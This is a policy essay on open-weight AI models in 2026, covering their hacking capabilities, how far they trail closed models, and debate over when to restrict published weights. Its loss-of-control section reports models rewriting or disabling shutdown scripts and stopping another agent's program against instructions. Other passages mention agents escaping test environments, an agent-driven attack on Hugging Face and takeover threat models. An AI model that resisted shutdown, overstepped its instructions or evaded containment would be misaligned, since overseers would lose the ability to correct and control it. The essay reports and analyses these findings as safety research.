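Three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports the warning, suggests that the alarm might be greater than the threat, because Kimi K3 failed to fully exploit any of the browser flaws. But Kimi K3's results can't show how dangerous GLM-5.3 is.

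In September, Anthropic claimed that GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic sells a rival product, so the claim needs support from someone with less at stake. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, only partly supports it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models and puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings could be true if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos on some tasks and falls short on others.

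Two later tests by private companies found a smaller gap. Vals, which evaluates AI models, had them try to break into two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a Wired report, says a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the objectives and a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol available only to approved users met about 81 per cent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to pass from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. An attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make several times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

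The Israeli firm A Security published the other test on 23 November. Its researchers built websites with 14 hidden flaws each and asked the models to find them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of 14 flaws (93 per cent) in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86 per cent and was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. Both matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But the closed models named in the report, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not the strongest that hackers or defenders might use. Finding flaws in a small website is also much easier than taking over a well-defended company.

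Closed models had made progress on that harder task. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy, which had many of the protections a careful company would use and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, a British government body, warned against concluding that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

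OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models made from April onwards. Kimi K3 succeeded once on The Last Ones, which is some evidence that they will, but it failed completely at the hardest stage of the browser test, which is evidence that they may take longer.

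### Loss of control

An AI system that people could not stop would need to find computers, copy itself onto them and avoid removal, all without permission. It would be harder to stop if it could also improve itself or design a better successor. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's August model for these abilities and found that the model had only a limited capacity to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

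The same model did sometimes resist being turned off. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports a similar finding by the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI about the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. This fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interference.

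These results show what models tend to do, and a tendency is dangerous only if the model has the skill to act on it. The fall from 39 to 2 per cent suggests that the model was trying to finish its task rather than to survive at any cost, and Fangcun's researchers read it the same way. That is less alarming than a fixed wish to survive, but the problem remains when an operator forgets to mention shutdown. Both groups also noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. This might make a model behave better than it would in use, or worse if it treats an obviously artificial shutdown as a puzzle.

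The results also leave out stronger open models. Concordia AI judged DeepSeek's August model less capable than the best open-weight models in all five risk areas it examined, including loss of control. The DeepSeek model's limited ability to copy itself therefore doesn't show that GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 is similarly limited. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers revealed that summer that AI agents had escaped from test environments. The independent researchers' case appears to have involved Kimi K3.

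Escaping from a test environment is much easier than surviving outside one. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so an escaped copy would need to run on a cluster of expensive chips without the owner noticing. A smaller model could hide more easily but would be less able to keep itself running. With open weights, though, a model doesn't have to escape. Someone can deliberately run it without supervision, tell it to gather money and computers, and ignore any request to turn it off. When weights are public, a model's abilities therefore matter more than its inclinations, because a reckless user can tell it to do things it might not do unprompted.

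Open models still trail in the skills needed to speed up AI research. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a new version of its general index of ability, which gives most of the weight to questions or answers that developers could not have seen. In one part, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, models write changes to real software projects, and the projects' maintainers decide whether they would accept them. The best open model whose weights were then available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on 28 per cent of the 132 tasks. On a test of scientific work at a computer, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent.

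Frontier laboratories also have better closed models, so an open model would do little to speed up their research. It could help a company or government that is further behind, which might matter if that developer were more reckless than the leaders. In Zero Energy, the two closed Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools over many hours. Nobody appears to have shown an open model doing such research for that long. If open models catch up within months, the reassuring results for DeepSeek's August model will soon no longer apply to the best open models.

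### How long the lag is

Estimates of the lag vary with the skill under test and the kind of test.

| Estimate | Period | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues | 2024 | Various tasks | 5 to 22 |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, using outside data | December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
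| AISI | To July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI estimates the overall gap between open and closed models using an index that combines many tests. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI (2026) similarly found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but lagged behind the best American models.

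These figures may understate how far open models lag, because a developer can train a model to do well on public test questions without making it equally good at new ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private material, the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, as open, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The revised index also gave more weight to practical tasks, so the move to private material may not explain all of the increase.

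The most advanced closed models are a better guide than current open models to what open models will be able to do within a year, as the NTIA recognised in 2024. Even a ten-month lag between closed and open models would therefore weaken the common argument that, because present open models are harmless, governments have years to decide what to do about dangerous ones. No open model could finish The Last Ones when Mythos Preview did so in April, but one could by the end of July.

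Testing also uses up part of the lag. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. With a four-month lag, defenders would have had one month between learning the result and facing an open model with the same ability, and with a seven-month lag they would have had four. That is enough time for a company to change many of its passwords and update its software, but rarely enough to pass a law.

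A short lag also weakens the precedent argument. If a norm of withholding takes years to form and dangerous open models are months away, withholding a harmless model now would establish the norm too late. Someone who believes the short estimates has more reason to want tests and emergency powers than a slow change in professional habits. The precedent argument works best if the lag is long enough for the norm to form but the danger is close enough to worry about.

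### Danger that grows after release

One objection to Marks's protocol was that a published model can become more dangerous after it is tested, for example through further training. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the training done after a base model is built. Z.AI thought GLM-5.3's hacking skills were serious enough to delay publishing its weights. But most of what the model had learned was already in GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download in June. Another developer with enough computing power, data and skill might have produced similar abilities from those weights. Few outsiders have Z.AI's resources, but only one would need to succeed and share the improved model.

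People can also specialise a model in a dangerous field, and developers can make this harder by leaving material on that field out of the original training data. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Models trained without hazardous biology scored near chance on tests of that knowledge. They still scored well below unfiltered models after further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about the missing subject. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required. But every defence the researchers tested failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the missing information. The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, so the protection may not work for the largest models.

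Better tools can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. A Security ran each model inside a system of four cooperating agents, where a cheap open model outperformed more expensive closed ones. AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all have improved the Zero Energy results. Engineers will keep improving such software, and each improvement also works on models already released.

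If the direct risk from a model will grow after its release, that is a reason to withhold it even if doing so would set no precedent. Suppose a model adds 10 expected deaths in its first year, and the annual number doubles each year as tools improve. The total over five years is 310, so a decision based only on the first year would leave out 300 expected deaths. A developer who expects this growth has to judge the model by what people could do with it later, with better tools than exist today.

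Later improvements in tools and training can make a published model more dangerous. This adds little to what newer models make possible as long as developers keep publishing stronger ones, because nobody will bother to upgrade an old model. But if developers stop publishing because of a restriction, the last strong model released before it would be the best available to anyone determined to misuse one, and all the later improvements would go into that model. People who expect governments to restrict open weights soon therefore have more reason to worry about the models published just before that happens.

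The argument still can't justify withholding every model. GPT-2 has been public since 2019, and seven years of better tools have not made it dangerous, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned only to continue web pages can't become very capable. More capable models need less improvement to become dangerous, and Kimi K3, which has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2, has already finished a simulated attack on a company network.

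### Existential-scale and catastrophic risk

The open-weight models of 2026 probably do not pose an existential risk. The one detailed public assessment of an open model's ability to copy and improve itself found little ability to do either, and the largest open models would need scarce hardware to keep running without human help. More capable closed models have broken out of test environments without causing a permanent loss of control. No test suggests that an open model could help someone make a disease that would kill everyone, which is much harder than reviving a known virus.

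That judgement is less well supported for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 than for the DeepSeek model Concordia AI examined, and it would be rash to extend it to models that match GPT-6 Astra. It also assumes that the models did not hide their abilities. The evidence leaves this uncertain, because the DeepSeek models often seemed to know when they were being tested.

A catastrophe that humanity would survive is harder to rule out, mainly because of biological risks. The leading open models of late 2026 are probably more knowledgeable than those tested in the only randomised trial, which was too small to rule out that the models doubled novices' success rate. Nobody has shown that the current models make a deadly outbreak more likely. But in 2025 Greenblatt estimated that an open model with the biological abilities Anthropic feared Claude Opus 4 might have would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation,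 and no published evidence shows that GLM-5.3 lacks those abilities.

The evidence that open models can help attackers is strongest for hacking, but the harm it shows falls short of mass death. Kimi K3 can attack poorly defended companies, and later open models are probably better at it. The tests simulated the networks of ordinary businesses, where a successful attack means stolen data, ransom payments and lost work. To kill large numbers of people, an attacker would have to cause a prolonged shutdown of something like a power grid or a region's hospitals, and none of these tests measured whether an open model could do that.

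## Can restriction wait until harm appears?

People who think today's open models could break into badly defended companies, but could not end humanity, still have to decide when to ask for restrictions. Scott Alexander, who fears AI takeover, argued in August 2026 that safety advocates should wait. He expects a warning shot, a limited harm that alerts governments and the public before a much larger one, and thinks governments will respond to it by restricting open weights. If he is right, the precedent argument is much weaker, because frightened governments would act even without an established norm.

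### Alexander's argument

His reasoning in *Open Questions On Open Weights* runs as follows:

1. Voters and governments resist paying to prepare for a threat, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it strikes. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the break-in at Hugging Face.
2. Asking for early action therefore costs a lot of political capital. It is worth the price only if waiting for the first harm would be too late.
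3. Takeover by a superintelligent AI passes that test. Such a system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years.
4. Criminal hacking with open models fails the test. It might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.
5. Bioterrorism is more frightening but probably fails it too, because the first attacks that AI makes worse would be small.
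6. Supporters of open weights are powerful and sure that they are right. Safety advocates who fought them now would lose, and would have no goodwill left for anything else.
7. Advocates should therefore say, "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action".

Alexander would still support a policy that was good on other grounds and happened to hurt open weights, as long as its supporters admitted the damage. He also thinks defenders using open models might cope with the attacks, so nobody would have to give those models up. That outcome would "shock" him, but he thinks little would be lost by finding out.

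### Whether open weights add to the danger of takeover

Alexander does not think the third step justifies restricting weights early. An open model could also take over, but he thinks open weights add little to this danger. Nobody knows how to align AI, so hobbyists would not be ruining something the big companies had under control. If the companies do solve the problem, their closed models will be about six months ahead and can help people prepare for a dangerous open one. He was more worried when OpenAI announced its original plan to be open, because he assumed anyone with a copy of an advanced AI could develop it further, but doing that now takes far more computing power than most people have.

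Alexander's argument leaves out a third possibility, in which a company has a model that it cannot trust but can contain. The company might monitor the model, limit what it can do and switch it off when it misbehaves. People who downloaded an equally untrustworthy model could skip those precautions. Open weights would then add to the risk of takeover, and an early restriction might be worthwhile by Alexander's test.

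Alexander's six-month estimate is also disputed. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" in fields such as hacking. They cited an American developer's claim that the newest model from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. That gap is close to Alexander's estimate, and Epoch AI's comparison put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The committees and Alexander disagree more about whether half a year is long enough to prepare than about the length of the lag.

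### Whether the first biological attack would be small

Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero. Most classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, are also hard to use on a large scale. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. In his scenario, an attack with anthrax letters kills two people instead of one, and the government panics and bans open weights.

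A median barely reflects rare disasters. If 99 attacks kill nobody and the hundredth kills a million people, the median is zero but the average is 10,000. Most of Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year comes from such rare disasters. AI might also make attackers more effective suddenly rather than gradually. Someone who could previously produce only anthrax might, with a model's help, produce a contagious virus, with no intermediate stage in which attacks killed only a few people.

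Alexander's own strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. The chance of this depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose that attempts come at random, on average once a year. Going from twice to about a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings. If effectiveness doubles every four months, that takes three years, and the chance of no attempt in that time is about 5 per cent. If it doubles every month, that takes nine months, and the chance is about 47 per cent.

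He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. With two attempts a year, the 47 per cent falls to 22. But an attack works as a warning only if investigators learn that an open model helped. If they missed half of the cases, the figure would return to 47 per cent. The calculation shows that Alexander's confidence depends on fairly slow progress or fairly frequent attacks. It cannot show that no warning would come, because nobody has good estimates of its inputs.

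His other reply is that hacking alone will be enough to alarm people. This is plausible, because the same weights can help with both hacking and biology, so a general ban prompted by hacking would reduce both risks. A narrower response might not reduce both. For example, if lawmakers required developers to test only for hacking, a model that was poor at hacking but good at virology would pass.

Alexander's advice could be right even if no warning came. Suppose waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of a first attack that kills a million people, an expected loss of 100,000 lives. A campaign for early restriction with a 1 per cent chance of preventing that attack would save 1,000 lives in expectation. If advocates could save more lives by spending the same effort on DNA screening, that would be the better choice. So his conclusion depends at least as much on his claim that a campaign would fail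 as on his claim that the first harm would be small.

### What a ban could do after the first attack

To react to an attack, a government has to know what the attacker used. The two House committees warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Nobody can monitor a model on a private computer the way Anthropic monitors Claude, so open models may give fewer early signs of misuse than closed ones.

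A ban also leaves existing copies in circulation. Suppose a developer publishes a model in January, a criminal uses it in June, and a legislature bans further releases in December. By then people can download everything developers published in those eleven months, including models stronger than the one the criminal used. The two House committees estimated that stripping the safeguards from Z.AI's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, so the refusals built into those copies would not stop attackers for long.

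How much a late restriction would help depends on the kind of harm. A ban on newer models after a wave of hacking would give companies time to repair the flaws attackers had exploited, but after a biological attack, a copycat could use the same weights the next week, long before a vaccine was ready. Governments would still have some options, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

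Officials in a hurry may also restrict the wrong thing. In the summer of 2026, the White House flagged a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the resulting export controls forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. Because those models were closed, Anthropic could switch them off and later restore them. An emergency ban on open weights would be harder to get right. If officials had imposed one after the Hugging Face attack and enforced it against existing copies, Hugging Face could have lost the Chinese model it was using to investigate.

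Advocates can reduce this danger by drafting a good rule before the emergency, which takes less political capital than passing one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft AI law on 4 June 2026, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. They then split it into separate bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Alexander's advice to take no action would be more persuasive if it made an exception for this kind of preparation.

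### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a warning shot on record in the United States. The agents that carried it out ran on OpenAI's closed models, so withholding the weights of open models would not have stopped them. The incident is also evidence for having some capable open models available to defenders, because closed models' safeguards had blocked the Hugging Face team's investigation.

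The incident is not evidence that open models are safe. If open models trail closed ones by months, somebody may soon be able to run a similar group of agents on downloaded weights, and no developer could shut those agents down. The incident can therefore be used to argue for or against restricting open weights. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that such incidents expose the danger of relying largely on closed models. The Cato Institute, which opposes restrictions on open weights, made the same argument from this one, though it wrongly named Claude as the attacker. People who fear an AI takeover could reply that the agents acted without permission, regardless of who held their weights.

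Lawmakers responded quickly, but not with rules on open weights. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a bill prompted by the attack would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way of suspending their systems. Developers cannot suspend copies on other people's machines, so unless the bill made an exception, it could amount to a ban on publishing advanced weights. That would be an example of the incidental damage Alexander is willing to accept. In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler also cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards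 agency develop ways to find and control AI agents.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. In mid-September, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could slow down voluntarily, and that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China. WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election.

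Officials had also begun preparing before the attack, so some of the government's activity was not a reaction to it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the White House issued an order seeking early access to AI models two days before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft. Both came in June. In the five months after the attack, Congress did less than Alexander's first step would suggest.

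Alexander could answer that the attack killed nobody and mainly affected one company, so it was too small to provoke the reaction he describes. That may be true, but then he needs to say roughly how large a harm would be enough. A threshold of billions of dollars in damage would mean accepting many smaller attacks first.

### The breaches at South Korean banks

An attack that matched Alexander's forecast more closely came within two months of his essay. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The two House committees, relying on public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for probing networks that ran on a DeepSeek model. Whether withholding the weights would have helped depends on how the attacker ran the model, since DeepSeek also offers access through its own service.

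In Washington, the breaches, which involved hacking with an open model, added to the case against Chinese models but did not lead to a general ban on open weights. The committees described the breaches as an early warning, but in their report they also complained that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they called for a national initiative to build one, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training.

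This is only weak evidence against Alexander's prediction that everyone will panic and ban open weights, because the damage was in another country and governments usually react more strongly to harm at home. South Korea's response is a better test of his prediction than the US government's.

### American policy on open weights, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, partly so that the world would build on American rather than Chinese technology. The administration never withdrew that general support, but in 2026 it turned its attention to Chinese models. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", and two House committees began to investigate which American companies were using Chinese AI.

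Kimi K3 intensified the policy dispute in July. GZERO Media reported that the White House was considering adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which restricts American dealings with listed foreign companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen technology by training on American models' outputs. The technology companies responded with their public letter. Nvidia also formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open cybersecurity tools, but CNN noted that Google and OpenAI, which had signed the letter, did not join.

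The threatened measures might not have kept dangerous weights out of reach anyway. Z.AI is on the Entity List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American technology, but people can still download its models.

In early August the administration settled on a plan to review advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the review would be voluntary and would exclude open models. CNN's sources said the exclusion applied "at least for now", and officials told CNN that no ban on Chinese models was being prepared. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covered.

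A bill to promote American open models, Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, five days after its introduction. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) says the Commerce Department would have to remove barriers to the use of American open models and assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries. The assessments would cover safeguards against misuse and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The bill requires them for foreign models, but American models could have the same dangerous abilities.

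The most far-reaching restriction also concerned a foreign supplier. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the Homeland Security secretary signed the order on 24 July, the date on the companies' letter, and that the department made it public in October. The department's reasons included security flaws and DeepSeek's storage of user data in China. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. It does not stop private citizens from downloading the weights, and the main reasons for it would apply equally to a closed Chinese model.

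By the end of November, officials were discussing a milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says companies such as Airbnb might have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing.

| Measure | What it targets | Position by early December 2026 |
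|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review before release | The most powerful closed models | Adopted, with open models left out in August |
| DeepSeek order | One Chinese company's products in federal civilian agencies | In force since July |
| New sanctions or listings after Kimi K3 | Chinese AI laboratories | Considered, but no punitive action reported |
| Disclosure of Chinese AI use | American companies | Under discussion |
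| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Support for American open models, risk assessments of foreign ones | Passed a subcommittee, with no later vote apparent |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of the most capable models | Under revision |
| The two committees' recommendations | Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | Published on 20 November |

After the November election, a strong reaction to the events of 2026 could still come in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and that in an exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had called in September for immediate action to slow AI development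 in general, though not specifically for action on published weights.

### The price of opposing open weights

Anthropic's experience is the best available evidence on Alexander's claim about political capital. The company asked only for mandatory tests and declined to sign the industry letter, yet critics accused it of using safety to protect its business. If such a mild position drew that accusation, a campaign against harmless models would presumably draw harsher criticism.

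But open weights were only one cause of Anthropic's isolation. Axios also lists the company's support for state AI laws and the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it in February, after a fight over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The isolation also did Anthropic little visible harm. Its models still ranked near the top, and corporate customers kept paying. On 12 September, less than two months after the quarrel over the letter, Amodei called for slower AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Anthropic may have lost some goodwill over open weights, but it had enough left to win their support on a matter it cared about more.

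This does not refute Alexander, because a company worth nearly a trillion dollars can withstand hostility that might ruin a small advocacy group. He says most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral on open weights. Some supporters of open models suspected them anyway. Neutrality earned them less goodwill than he might have hoped, though they could have lost more by fighting openly.

### What an earlier campaign could have changed

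The decision to leave open models out of the August review seems to have been the easiest to influence. Officials settled it in private within weeks, and including open models would not have banned anything. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wrote in September that what Washington should do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention. Advocates who had pressed for equal testing since the spring might have got it, though Amodei publicly asked for the same thing in July and did not get it. A voluntary review would also have done little about Moonshot or DeepSeek, which could have declined to take part.

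An earlier campaign would probably not have produced a ban after Kimi K3. Parts of the administration already wanted to act for national security reasons, but officials held back because they feared how industry and Beijing would react. Safety advocates could not have removed either fear. If the New York Times was right that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, two of the country's most influential AI companies had not secured them by December.

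A campaign for restrictions that began in 2023, before so many companies depended on open weights, would have faced weaker opposition. But it might have won a policy that did not last, like the safety review that President Trump abolished and later revived. An American rule also would not have bound the Chinese developers whose models caused the alarm in 2026.

Nobody prominent campaigned to withhold harmless models in these years, and most safety groups stayed neutral, so it's impossible to tell from these events whether early campaigning would have worked. A campaign might have shifted the August review, or turned lawmakers who were undecided about open weights into committed defenders of them. Support for American open models and hostility towards Chinese ones both had strong backing without any help from safety advocates, so a campaign could realistically have changed at most the details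 of the rules, such as whether the Open-Source AI Leadership Act required the same risk assessments for American models.
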